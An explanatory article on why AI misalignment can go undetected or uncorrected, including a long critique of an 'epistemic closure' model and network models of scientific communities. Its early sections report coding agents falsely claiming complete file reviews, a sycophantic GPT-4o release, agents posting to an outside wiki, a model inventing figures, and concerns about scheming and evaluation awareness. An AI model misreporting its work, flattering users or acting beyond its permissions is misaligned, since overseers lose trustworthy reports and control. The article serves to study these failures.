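# Institutional and epistemic barriers to detecting and correcting AI misalignment

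## What would make a misalignment undetected or irreversible?

AI alignment is research and engineering aimed at making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. A system is misaligned when its behaviour or objectives depart from that intention. Developers find and fix many such faults in their ordinary work. A smaller body of research examines how a fault could go unfixed, either because the available evidence does not show it or because the people who could fix it do not. This work draws on the philosophy of science, safety engineering, the economics of competing technologies and studies of people who supervise machines.

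Coding agents, which are language models that open files and run commands by themselves, sometimes misreport their work to users. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files, including the code of a billing service and a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set was small enough for the model to take in at once, so lack of room cannot explain a skipped file. The agents left files untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as touched if the agent received a single line unique to it. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent misled the user by claiming a complete review or not mentioning the gap. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 touched every file in 47 of its 100 runs and falsely claimed full coverage in 39. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects at about 1.8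 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

Severe cases look much rarer in ordinary use. Selena Zhang's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), from the research group Transluce, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The two results differ partly because Smyth and colleagues set long reviews and counted any undisclosed omission.

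A false claim of a complete review is a misalignment even if the skipped files held nothing important. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, distinguishes misalignment from harm in this way. An aligned system can do damage by accident, and a misaligned one may do none. If every bad result counted as misalignment, the word would cover any failure, and no test could refute a claim that a system was misaligned. Großmann therefore wants observers to fix the intended target beforehand and compare the behaviour with it. He doubts that "human values" can ever supply one stable target, but grants that people can specify one for a narrow task. Reading a set of files and reporting which ones were read is a very narrow task.

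### The three steps of correction

To correct a fault deliberately, someone must detect it, someone with authority must acknowledge it, and someone must still be able to fix it. Suppose, for illustration, that each step by itself would succeed for 80% of faults, and that failures at different steps are independent. All three steps would then succeed for 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%, of faults, leaving nearly half uncorrected. If the failures are not independent, the combined rate could be anywhere from 40%, if each step fails on a different fifth of faults, to 80%, if every step fails on the same fifth.

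*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) comes close to this scheme with "correctability", which requires that people be able to observe a system's state, that drift produce detectable signals, and that the system respond to adjustment. These properties bear on detection and repair, but acknowledgement depends on people and can fail on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyzes how successive protections break down, raises the possibility that evaluators correctly identify a danger and the developer deploys the system anyway.

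A small-scale example occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's behavioural tests had generally looked good and users in a small trial had liked the model, but no launch test tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive user data. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the fault was clear, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The signs before launch were faint and OpenAI acknowledged the problem too late to stop the release, but it could repair the fault quickly because it had an earlier model to restore.

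The case involved both epistemic and institutional barriers. An epistemic barrier keeps the available evidence from showing a misalignment, as the lack of a sycophancy test did here. An institutional barrier keeps people in an organisation or a field from looking for a misalignment, admitting it or acting on it. OpenAI's readiness to let trial users' approval outweigh its own testers' judgment was an institutional barrier. A better test would have helped only if the people deciding had been willing to hold back a popular model because of the result.

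When a company doesn't disclose misalignment, people outside it can easily remain unaware of it. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German software wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages. Reporting rules might not have revealed the episode. The European code sets deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web observed in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that a dormant wiki full of agent posts fits neither category cleanly. Reports under the code also go to the authorities, not the public. OpenAI has since adopted a framework for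 misalignment reports and described six incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. In one, a model could not find earnings figures for a Californian county, so it invented some and presented them as facts from a legitimate source.

### Alignment proxies and overall safety assessments

Nobody can measure the alignment of a very capable system directly, because that would mean giving it the opportunity to do serious harm and waiting to see what it did. Researchers therefore use alignment proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for alignment. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives several examples, including honesty tests, probes of a model's internal workings, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models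 that researchers have deliberately given a fault to study it. Someone has to judge how far good behaviour on a test predicts good behaviour elsewhere. That judgement gets harder if the model shows evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

An overall safety assessment is the judgement, drawn from all the evidence together, of how likely a system is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues treat it as an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming, where scheming means the covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. An assessment can go wrong although each study behind it is sound within its stated uncertainty, because the evidence may be correlated: the findings share an assumption, a method or a source, and so can all be wrong together. Take ten reassuring studies, each with a one-in-five chance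 of being mistaken. If their errors are independent, all ten mislead at once about one time in ten million. If all ten rest on a single assumption, and that assumption has a one-in-five chance of being false and taking every study down with it, they mislead together one time in five. (The numbers are invented; the structure of the problem is the one that Bowkis and colleagues describe.)

In the same paper, Bowkis and colleagues write that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models tend to spell out their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. They worry about later models, whose work people will find harder to check.

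### A misaligned model and a mistaken field

Writers on these barriers often conflate a model that departs from its intended target with a research community that holds a wrong theory about how to build or test such models. Either problem can occur without the other. Researchers may understand the alignment problem well, fail to align a particular model, and know that they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish this from the case that concerns them, in which researchers have failed but are confident that they succeeded. Researchers may also hold a wrong theory while their current models behave tolerably, perhaps because the models are too weak for the mistake to matter.

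A whole field can be wrong without AI being involved, as physics was about the luminiferous aether. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that this medium carried light waves, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues use the episode to show that whole disciplines misjudge evidence, and also that repeated testing usually corrects them. They doubt that alignment research can rely on the same correction, since the decisive test of an over-optimistic assessment might be the deployment of a misaligned system. On their account, alignment research could be mostly right or mostly wrong at any given moment without anyone being able to tell which.

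*Epistemic Closure and the Irreversibility of Misalignment* (Williams, 2025) is the clearest example of inferring irreversible AI misalignment from a field's neglect of an idea. It uses "epistemic closure" for a state in which a field's filters keep it from understanding ideas that would correct it, and offers as evidence the field's neglect of a framework for decentralised collective intelligence. The abstract then warns of "irreversible misalignment" in AI itself. For that to follow, the neglected idea must be correct, developers must be unable to align their systems without it, and the resulting faults must be beyond repair. Evidence that reviewers ignored a proposal doesn't support any of these claims.

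There is little direct evidence about research practices in the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers for independent verification, meaning a check by people who neither produced the claim nor depend on those who did. None of the ten cited such a check of its central claim. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that do so runs from 0 to 27.8%, and Navaie coded the papers alone. The measure is also strict, because a new paper cannot cite a replication done after it was published. Nine of the ten substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks. Even a larger sample would only describe research practice, since a poorly verified paper can still be right about the model it studied.

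A field can go astray by reaching wrong answers or by working on what is easy to study rather than what matters most. The second problem is known as the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

### Costly to reverse and impossible to reverse

This literature applies "irreversible" to problems that vary widely in how hard they are to reverse. At the easy end, Dongmei Zhang (2026) found in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that sorting out a false work report took users an average of 4.3 further turns of conversation and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The GPT-4o rollback took a day. Changing data centres and supply chains is far harder, but still possible.

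Lock-in means that a belief or an arrangement has become so entrenched that contrary evidence no longer changes it, but authors differ on whether it must be irreversible or only hard to reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses the term for choices that become "difficult to reverse". *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, defines it as past choices making alternatives effectively inaccessible, but also applies it to infrastructure that is merely costly to replace. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines it as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief and derives mathematical conditions for it. A reader who applies a conclusion from one of these works to another can therefore mistake something that is expensive to reverse for something that is impossible to reverse.

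Reversibility also depends on what has to be reversed. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic model, but not advice that people had already followed. *Metis AI* (2026) uses the term "consequential irreversibility" for digital actions whose legal, financial or institutional effects spread through human affairs and cannot be undone, such as a judge publishing a sentence. Even this example is partly reversible, since an appeal court can quash the sentence but cannot give back the years served. The time available for repair therefore depends on how fast the consequences spread. Navaie concludes that safety claims should require stricter evidence as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to undo.

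### Obstacles and feedback loops

In a self-reinforcing feedback loop, an error weakens the checks that would have caught it. An ordinary obstacle also makes a fault harder to find, but it does not grow worse. OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test was an ordinary obstacle. The failure led the company to strengthen its checks by starting to add such tests to its launch process, but only because the fault had become visible.

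Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how a person who supervises an AI agent might approve one action after another, stop paying close attention, and gradually lose the skill needed to spot mistakes. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could then shape the next model. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential", and their position paper draws on studies of automation but does not measure the whole loop. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models a related process among many users, in which delegating to AI saves each person effort and brings gains from coordination, but heavy delegation spreads undetected errors and erodes people's ability to evaluate the results. The loss to society could outlast any single fault. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that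 the gravest AI safety failure may be the erosion of the mechanisms by which people and institutions detect, contest and correct error.

Errors can escape detection permanently if checks weaken over time, as a calculation with hypothetical figures shows. Suppose reviewers inspect a system in successive rounds and nobody introduces new errors. If each round has a constant 50% chance of catching each remaining error, about 6% of errors survive four rounds and eventually none do. Now suppose each miss halves the next round's chance, because a clean result makes people look less hard, so the chances run 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% and so on. After four rounds 31% of errors remain, and about 29% are never caught, however long the reviews continue.

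| Errors still present after | Constant 50% chance | Chance halves after each miss | Chance falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Round 2 | 25% | 38% | 33% |
| Round 3 | 12.5% | 33% | 25% |
| Round 4 | 6% | 31% | 20% |
| Unlimited rounds | 0% | 29% | 0% |

Declining scrutiny makes errors permanent only if it declines fast enough. In the last column, scrutiny also declines, yet every error is eventually detected, though it takes 99 rounds to reduce the undetected share to 1%. The difference is the total of the detection chances over all rounds. In the halving example, the chances add up to only 100%, so some errors are never detected. If the total grows without limit, as it does whenever scrutiny keeps some minimum level, the undetected share shrinks towards zero.

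The constant check also has a weakness, because developers keep changing their systems. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes an "Alignment Drift Hypothesis", which holds that an initially aligned system will generally drift into misalignment after enough successive modifications, even if developers select for alignment with fixed and unreliable metrics. Its author does not think this is always true, but simple arithmetic shows how faults can persist despite repeated checks. If each round of changes adds one new fault and the check catches half of those present, the number left after each check settles at one.

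Data on how people supervise coding agents suggest that routine scrutiny has declined but not collapsed. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, Anthropic's study of its agent Claude Code found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. The same study found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to intervene when something looks wrong instead of approving each step. This approach would miss an agent that skipped half the files and then wrote a tidy report of a complete review, because nothing in the report would look wrong.

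## What does the epistemic closure model claim, and does it hold?

In a paper on epistemic closure posted in April 2025, Andy Williams of the Nobeah Foundation in Nairobi argues that alignment researchers rely on formal axioms, empirical tests and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), and may be unable to recognise a solution that comes from outside these methods. According to the abstract, cognitive, institutional, social and infrastructural filters together make many proposals unreadable to the people who evaluate them. Williams combines the filters in a "weighted closure model". He supports it partly with an AI system's analysis of how people received his own framework, decentralized collective intelligence, which he also offers as the remedy.

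### The four filters

The abstract names the filters without defining them. Williams's other writing contains examples that seem to fit each filter, though matching them is an interpretation.

A cognitive filter operates in the reader's mind. Williams told a commenter on an internet forum that readers give up if a text doesn't soon convince them that it matters, which limits how complex an idea its author can get across. Even a correct argument could lose a machine-learning specialist on the first page if it draws on cognitive science, graph theory and systems thinking.

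Institutional filters include organisations' rules for funding research. In *Why Linear AI Safety Hits a Wall*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Williams complains that most major laboratories want to see empirical success before they fund a new approach. His own approach would need a large pilot before it could show any success.

In *Expanding AI and AI Alignment Discourse*, Williams gives an example of a social filter, in which some ideas gain ground because a well-established figure introduced them. Williams adds that researchers may dismiss an idea because its author writes in an unfamiliar style.

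The infrastructural filter is the hardest to define. It presumably covers the channels through which ideas travel, such as a comment box too small for a full algorithm or a grant scheme with no category for interdisciplinary work.

### Adding scores and multiplying pass rates

The abstract gives neither the equation of the weighted model nor its weights. The two formulas below are a reconstruction for illustration, and Williams may have used neither. Let *b*₁ to *b*₄ be the shares of proposals that the four filters block, and let *w*₁ to *w*₄ be weights that sum to 1. A weighted sum gives a closure score:

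*C* = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + *w*₃*b*₃ + *w*₄*b*₄

If a proposal has to pass every filter, and the filters work independently of one another, the share that gets through is a product:

*P* = (1 − *b*₁)(1 − *b*₂)(1 − *b*₃)(1 − *b*₄)

With equal weights, the two formulas can give very different impressions of the same field.

| Strength of the filters | Closure score (sum) | Proposals that get through (product) |
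|---|---|---|
| Each blocks 20% | 0.20 | 41% |
| One blocks 80%, the others nothing | 0.20 | 20% |
| Each blocks 50% | 0.50 | 6% |
| One blocks everything, the others nothing | 0.25 | 0% |

The first two fields have the same score, although twice as many proposals get through in one as in the other. The last field scores only 0.25, yet no proposals get through. The choice of formula also affects which reforms look worthwhile. Weakening any filter lowers the score under the sum, but under the product, reforming three filters achieves nothing while the fourth blocks everything. The product also treats filters as independent, though real ones probably overlap. If four filters all block the same 20% of proposals, 80% get through instead of the 41% given by the product.

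Neither formula accounts for the quality of the blocked proposals. A field that rejects 94% of proposals could be closed, or it could be receiving many bad ones.

### Neglect as an attractor

Williams calls the repeated failure to assess frameworks like his a "structural attractor". An attractor is a state that a system settles into and returns to after small disturbances. He explains the mechanism in *Discovering Our Blind Spots and Cognitive Biases in AI Research and Alignment*, starting from what he calls the Collective Social Brain Hypothesis, the idea that human thinking evolved mainly for getting along in groups and only secondarily for finding the truth. On this account, individuals favour information that agrees with their group, and groups select members who share their outlook and treat agreement as a sign of truth. Institutions then fund and publish work that fits this outlook,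 and the community that produced the research also validates it.

Exclusion reinforces itself when it also removes the evidence that could show it was a mistake. In the funding example, a pilot can't get money without results that only a pilot could produce.

Neglect would be an attractor if interest in a neglected idea tended to shrink. Suppose 100 people take an interest in such an idea and the number changes by a constant factor each year. If each year's number is 80% of the last, about 11 people remain after ten years, and the idea is neglected again. If it is 120%, about 620 people are interested after ten years, and the idea is no longer neglected. But interest in a bad idea should die away too, so the attractor can explain why neglect persists without showing that the neglect is a mistake.

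The philosopher Nick Hughes gives a related account in *Epistemic Feedback Loops* that does not depend on a hypothesis about evolution. He describes cases in which people have gathered their evidence so badly that even beliefs based on it are irrational. Researchers in a field would be in this position if they read only proposals written in a familiar style and concluded that good ideas come in that style.

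### Decentralized collective intelligence

*Why Linear AI Safety Hits a Wall* proposes to remedy this by spreading oversight across many people and AI systems, which would exchange concepts through a shared "conceptual space" so that each can build on and refine what the others know. Williams calls this process "semantic backpropagation", after the method neural networks use to learn from their errors. He favours it because each new AI system can interact with all the existing ones, whereas each new auditor adds only one auditor's worth of checking. In *Deducing the Properties Required by General Collective Intelligence Platforms*, Williams makes a similar case for platforms that would raise a group's general problem-solving ability and could exponentially increase its capacity to form generalisations.

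The number of connections grows quickly, from 45 pairs among ten participants to 4,950 among a hundred, but this growth is quadratic, not exponential. Each pair is only an opportunity for a check, and mistaken concepts can spread through the same connections. The participants would also use one shared "fitness space" for their safety checks, so an error there could mislead all of them together. Decentralisation doesn't remove this problem of correlated evidence if everyone relies on the same standard.

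Williams mentions small knowledge graphs and toy models as prototypes and calls for larger pilots. In a pilot, researchers could plant faults in a set of AI systems and compare how many the network finds with how many the same participants find working separately. Until someone does this, the claim that the network scales better than ordinary oversight is a conjecture.

The claim that alignment needs such a network is harder to support, partly because of what Williams concedes elsewhere. In *Expanding AI and AI Alignment Discourse*, he writes that researchers have no test for whether a problem requires collective intelligence or merely benefits from it, and that no widely accepted framework predicts where centralised oversight becomes inadequate. Yet in the closure paper he warns of a predictable path to irreversible misalignment unless the field adopts his framework or "a similarly recursive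 model". Without such a test, nobody can know that alignment requires collective intelligence.

Williams later tried to prove a similar kind of necessity. *Why AI Alignment Is Not Reliably Achievable* (2025) presents a proof that systems lacking the full internal structure of a "functional model of intelligence" cannot satisfy a formal condition for preserving coherence, and concludes that these systems cannot stay reliably aligned in new situations. The conclusion also requires the premise that every reliably aligned system satisfies the condition. The proof could be valid without that premise being true of real systems. In *Why Alignment Fails Without a Functional Model of Intelligence*, Williams adds that even if his particular model turns out to be incomplete, alignment still requires some complete one. This makes the general claim much harder to refute, because showing that any given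 model fails would not disprove it.

### The evidence from AI systems

The closure paper's abstract mentions theoretical and empirical sources but describes only one, an AI system's "meta-analysis" of how people rejected or didn't engage with decentralized collective intelligence. A meta-analysis usually pools many studies under stated rules, but this one concerned the reception of a single framework. Even a flawless analysis of that case couldn't show that filters block *many* alignment proposals, and without a comparison with other proposals, it couldn't show that they blocked this one for the wrong reasons.

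Using an AI system as the analyst creates another difficulty. *Epistemic Closure and Falsifiability in AI-Mediated Self-Referential Systems* (2026), a philosophical preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes how a person who develops a theory with a language model can mistake the model's coherent answers for independent confirmation. Developers train these models to produce text that fits its context, so a model tends to evaluate a theory on the theory's own terms. The preprint offers arguments for this but no experiments, though the risk clearly applies to a paper that counts "simulated review" in its favour.

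Williams knows about the risk. He said on LessWrong that he had put his question to different models in separate conversations, with and without memory, and that he tries to prove ChatGPT's claims wrong even when they support him. These are sensible precautions against a fluke answer or flattery carried over from an earlier conversation. They protect less against errors that the models share, and Williams still chose the questions and judged the answers himself.

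In his paper on blind spots, Williams gave Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini scenarios involving uncommon errors of reasoning. Both identified the standard pitfalls but, in his judgement, produced no rare insights. When he showed them a list of the errors they had missed and told them to re-evaluate their responses, they mostly refined their earlier answers. Williams concluded that AI systems reflect human blind spots and that information alone doesn't correct those blind spots.

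The report of this test omits the model versions, prompts, number of scenarios and scoring rules. It also has no human comparison group, which is an important gap because Williams says that between 1% and 5% of professionals have exceptional "preemptive reasoning". Even at 5%, two professionals picked at random would both lack it about 90% of the time, so failure by two models would be unsurprising. Refining an answer is also a natural response to an instruction to re-evaluate it.

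If Williams is nevertheless right about the models, the result weakens his other paper. An AI system that cannot produce a rare insight, even after someone lists what it overlooked, seems poorly suited to judging whether reviewers have missed one.

### The request for a testable mechanism

One critic on LessWrong asked Williams for a "specific and mathematical" version of his argument, complaining that it was hard to find anything new beneath the marketing. Williams replied that he welcomed criticism and offered to send his semantic backpropagation algorithm and some case studies privately. He also asked whether a demand for mathematics might exclude truths that people can discern in other ways.

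The critic then had Claude list what the post lacked: a growth rate for the promised gains, a mathematical account of the algorithm, and a definition of what would count as decentralized collective intelligence. Claude recommended adding pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), numerical predictions, and experiments. Williams replied with an assessment by ChatGPT, which described the demand for a complete demonstration in a forum comment as gatekeeping.

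This reply is partly fair. A fully tested algorithm won't fit in a comment, and many good ideas exist in words before anyone writes them as equations. Williams had also referred to longer papers, which the critic gave no sign of having read. But a definition and one numerical prediction would easily have fit in a comment, and other readers can't check an algorithm sent in private.

The exchange is a poor example of non-engagement, since the critic had read the post, explained what was missing and remained interested in the subject. ChatGPT had also advised Williams to soften a sentence about the danger of confining alignment work to a community with a single predisposition, saying most of that community would find it confrontational. Williams quoted both versions, and the critic preferred the original. One reader's preference is only weak evidence against ChatGPT's prediction. However, the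 three newest of the six posts listed on Williams's profile drew no comments, while the three oldest drew 17 in total, some of them his own.

### Results that would count against the model

The closure paper treats neglect of the framework as a sign of closure, and its own "development and acceptance" as support for its central claim. In the blind-spots paper, Williams argues that a lack of evidence is no objection, because a field that excludes a perspective will leave little evidence of having done so. He is right that exclusion can leave little evidence. But if neglect, acceptance and missing evidence are all compatible with the theory, none of them can give it much support.

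An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% probability that the field is closed. A closed field would neglect the paper 95% of the time, and an open but busy field would neglect it 90% of the time. The observer should raise the probability of closure to 51% if the paper is neglected, or lower it to 33% if the paper is accepted. Whatever the exact figures, if neglect is evidence for closure, acceptance has to be evidence against it.

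Williams could reply that he is making two claims: that the field is closed, and that an author can overcome closure by modelling the constraints that sustain it. Early neglect would then support the first claim and later acceptance the second. These claims are consistent, but Williams says in the abstract that closure can *only* be overcome in this way, and one success cannot rule out other ways. He would need to show that comparable papers without such modelling fail. He already counted acceptance through "formal channels" in the abstract of the 2 April 2025 version, the only one on the preprint record, which lists no journal publication.

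*The Specification Trap* (2025) presents another theory about closure, one that is more clearly falsifiable. It concerns AI systems whose goals and conceptual framework cannot be revised by the process they govern. It predicts that such systems will not stay robustly aligned as their capabilities and autonomy grow and their circumstances change, and accepts that a single counterexample would refute the theory. The experiment would be difficult to run.

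Williams offers criteria for recognising a blind spot. The field must systematically exclude an insight that nobody has definitively refuted. The insight must also predict errors before they appear, require a change in foundational assumptions, and resemble ideas that other sciences first dismissed and later accepted. He suggests that three topics fit: deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing another aim; embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about; and instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to require the same means, such as resources. These are poor examples of exclusion. Navaie cites work on deceptive alignment as a standard reason for strict evidence in the field, and Williams himself cites a paper on embedded agency from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established alignment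 organisation. The field took up these ideas despite their strangeness, which is some evidence against a strong form of closure.

### How little a rejection reveals

Even if neglect is only weak evidence of closure, a field might still be losing most of its good ideas. Suppose researchers receive 10,000 unconventional proposals, of which 2% are sound. They reject 90% of the sound ones and 98% of the unsound ones. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

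| | Sound | Unsound | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% |
| Rejected | 180 | 9,604 | 1.8% |
| Accepted | 20 | 196 | 9.3% |

1.8% of rejected proposals are sound, so the field is right about more than 98% of its rejections, but it has also rejected 180 of the 200 sound proposals. Reviewers who checked their past rejections would find almost none to regret, even though an outside observer could fairly call the filter disastrous.

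A researcher learns very little about the field from having a proposal rejected. A more open field might reject only half of the sound proposals and the same 98% of the unsound ones. It would reject 97.0% of all proposals, compared with 97.8% in the more closed field. A researcher who initially thought the two equally likely should, after one rejection, assign a probability of about 50.2% to being in the more closed one.

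If the author knew that the proposal was sound, rejection would be much more informative. The rejection rates to compare would be 90% and 50%, and the probability that the field is the more closed one would rise to 64%. Williams's case therefore depends on evidence, independent of the proposal's reception, that decentralized collective intelligence works.

*Language is not a compression algorithm for anxiety* makes a more moderate argument. LessWrong's moderators had rejected a post by its writer, explaining that speculative theories take too long to evaluate and that most similar submissions had been wrong. The writer accepts this as a reasonable rule and doesn't defend the rejected post. But the writer worries about the sound ideas the rule discards, because missing an important alignment idea could be catastrophic, while reading a few dead ends does comparatively little harm.

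The amount of rereading needed depends heavily on how rare sound ideas are. In the example, reviewers would have to reread about 54 rejected proposals for each sound one. At five hours apiece, that is about seven weeks of work for one person, which seems worthwhile if the idea is important. If only one proposal in a thousand were sound, they would have to reread almost 1,100, which is nearly three years of work. They would also have to recognise the sound proposal on a second reading after missing it on the first.

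### Later citations and what survives

The model has had little visible influence on later work. Navaie lists the closure paper and a companion among the references for a proposed code of research norms, but bases the case for the code on safety engineering, studies of reproducibility and critiques of AI evaluation. Navaie's pilot count of research practices doesn't use Williams's filters or weights. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) also uses the phrase "epistemic closure", but for a state in which people and models increasingly learn from each other's output and lose the ability to take in new information from outside. That claim is about data and training and doesn't depend on how reviewers treat unusual proposals, so the shared phrase isn't evidence of influence.

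The parts of Williams's argument that hold up best don't depend on his framework. Filters can discard most sound ideas and still look accurate to the people running them. A research community that checks its own work can miss a mistake its members share, and the lack of independent checks in Navaie's small sample gives this some support. Some of the milder remedies are also reasonable. In *Expanding AI and AI Alignment Discourse*, Williams recommends that researchers stress-test unconventional ideas instead of screening them out, and that they study citation patterns for signs of narrowness. The rejected LessWrong writer suggests replacing silent rejections with structured rebuttals, which would at least leave a record that others could check.

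Researchers could measure the filters directly. To test whether style biases reviewers, they could write the same sound argument in the field's usual idiom and in an unfamiliar one, then give each version to different reviewers. The closure model predicts a large gap between the scores, so the absence of a large gap would count against the model. To estimate how many good ideas the field loses, they could pick 500 old rejections at random and pay outsiders to assess them without knowing who wrote them. If the invented figures above were accurate, about nine of the 500 would be sound.

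## Can careful researchers settle on a wrong answer together?

Williams blames filters that stop researchers from understanding a new idea. But a field can also drop a good idea that everyone understood and tested fairly. Philosophers of science study this with network models, in which simulated researchers run experiments, share results with some or all of their colleagues, and change their beliefs to fit the evidence. Even when none of them is biased or careless, the whole group sometimes settles on the worse of two methods.

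Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) presents one of the earliest and most influential of these models, adapted from work by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It introduces the model with four medical researchers choosing between a well-understood treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on whichever treatment looks better to them, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both happen to get mildly discouraging results, which had a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment was better and a 60% chance if it was worse.

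The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. After the four researchers share these results, their probabilities fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody now favours the new treatment, so the group never tests it again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about 56% and would have run another experiment.

The loss is permanent because researchers learn about the new treatment only if someone chooses to test it, not from work on the old one. They could recover from a bad start if they kept getting evidence about the new treatment regardless of what they believed.

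### The updating rule

The researchers update by Bayes's rule. With only two possibilities, that the new method is better or that it is worse, the rule is easiest to apply to odds:

new odds = old odds × P(result if better) / P(result if worse)

A probability of 66% is odds of about 1.94 to 1. Each discouraging result multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, so two of them lower the odds to about 0.86 to 1, a probability of 46%.

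Zollman's 2010 version lets researchers consider every possible success rate for the new method, as Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain. Each belief is a beta distribution, a curve over the rates from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After *n* trials with *s* successes, α becomes α + *s* and β becomes β + *n* − *s*. The researcher's estimate of the success rate is the average of the curve:

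estimate = (α + *s*) / (α + β + *n*)

A researcher who starts with no preference among the rates has a uniform belief, with α and β both equal to 1. The estimate after *n* trials is then (1 + *s*) / (2 + *n*).

### Five teams and one unlucky experiment

Suppose the old method is known to succeed 50% of the time, and the new one succeeds 60% of the time, though nobody knows this yet. A team starts with a uniform prior over the new method's success rate, tries the method ten times, and abandons it if the estimated rate falls below 50%. Five successes give an estimate of 6/12, so the team continues, but four give 5/12, so it gives up. The team has about a 17% chance of getting four or fewer successes and abandoning the better method.

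What happens to a field of five such teams depends on how they use one another's work.

| How the teams decide | Chance that all five abandon the better method |
|---|---|
| One team runs ten trials and the other four adopt its verdict | 17% |
| Each team runs ten trials and all follow the pooled results | 6% |
| Each team runs ten trials and decides alone | 0.01% |

If four teams adopt the first team's verdict without testing it, the field is no more reliable than a single team, although its agreement might look like five separate confirmations. If the teams pool fifty trials, they reach the wrong verdict only if the method succeeds 24 times or fewer. If they decide independently, each team has a probability of about 0.17 of being wrong, and the probability that all five are wrong is roughly one in 8,000.

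The drawback of separate decisions is that they often divide the field. After the first ten trials, there is a 60% chance that some teams abandon the new method while others keep it. The 0.01% also covers only this first stage. When the teams eventually compare results, those with unlucky results could still persuade the others to abandon the better method.

Copying a verdict can be reasonable for each team even though it harms the group. Economists call this an information cascade. Zollman (2025) illustrates it in *Beliefs and Social Networks* with a bag of red and blue marbles. People privately draw three marbles each, then take turns announcing which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose the first three people say red and the fourth has drawn two blues and a red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out the fourth person's draw, and the second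 announcement is slight further evidence for red. The fourth person should therefore say red, and so should everyone after them. Their announcements add almost no information, because they would have said red whatever they had drawn.

In laboratory versions of this game, groups largely fail to use all their information, as the theory predicts. But some players ignore the earlier announcements and go by their own marbles, which gives later players new information.

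### When sharing less helps

To test the effect of communication, Zollman simulated groups in which everyone saw everyone's results and groups in which researchers were arranged in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. Researchers in the ring found the better method more often but took longer. He then tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Among the six-person networks, the share of possible links in use predicted success better than any other common measure, and networks with fewer links were more reliable. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any link would have split the group in two.

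Sparse networks do better in this model because a run of bad luck affects fewer people. After disappointing results, about four times as many people switched methods in a highly connected network as in a sparse one. When only one person was still testing the better method, the highly connected network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations under a much wider range of conditions and found that the benefit is confined to hard problems. Zollman had compared a method that works 50% of the time with one that works 50.1% of the time. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group fell below two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5% or more. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With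 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring succeeded every time and the fully connected group succeeded 99.12% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the connected group.

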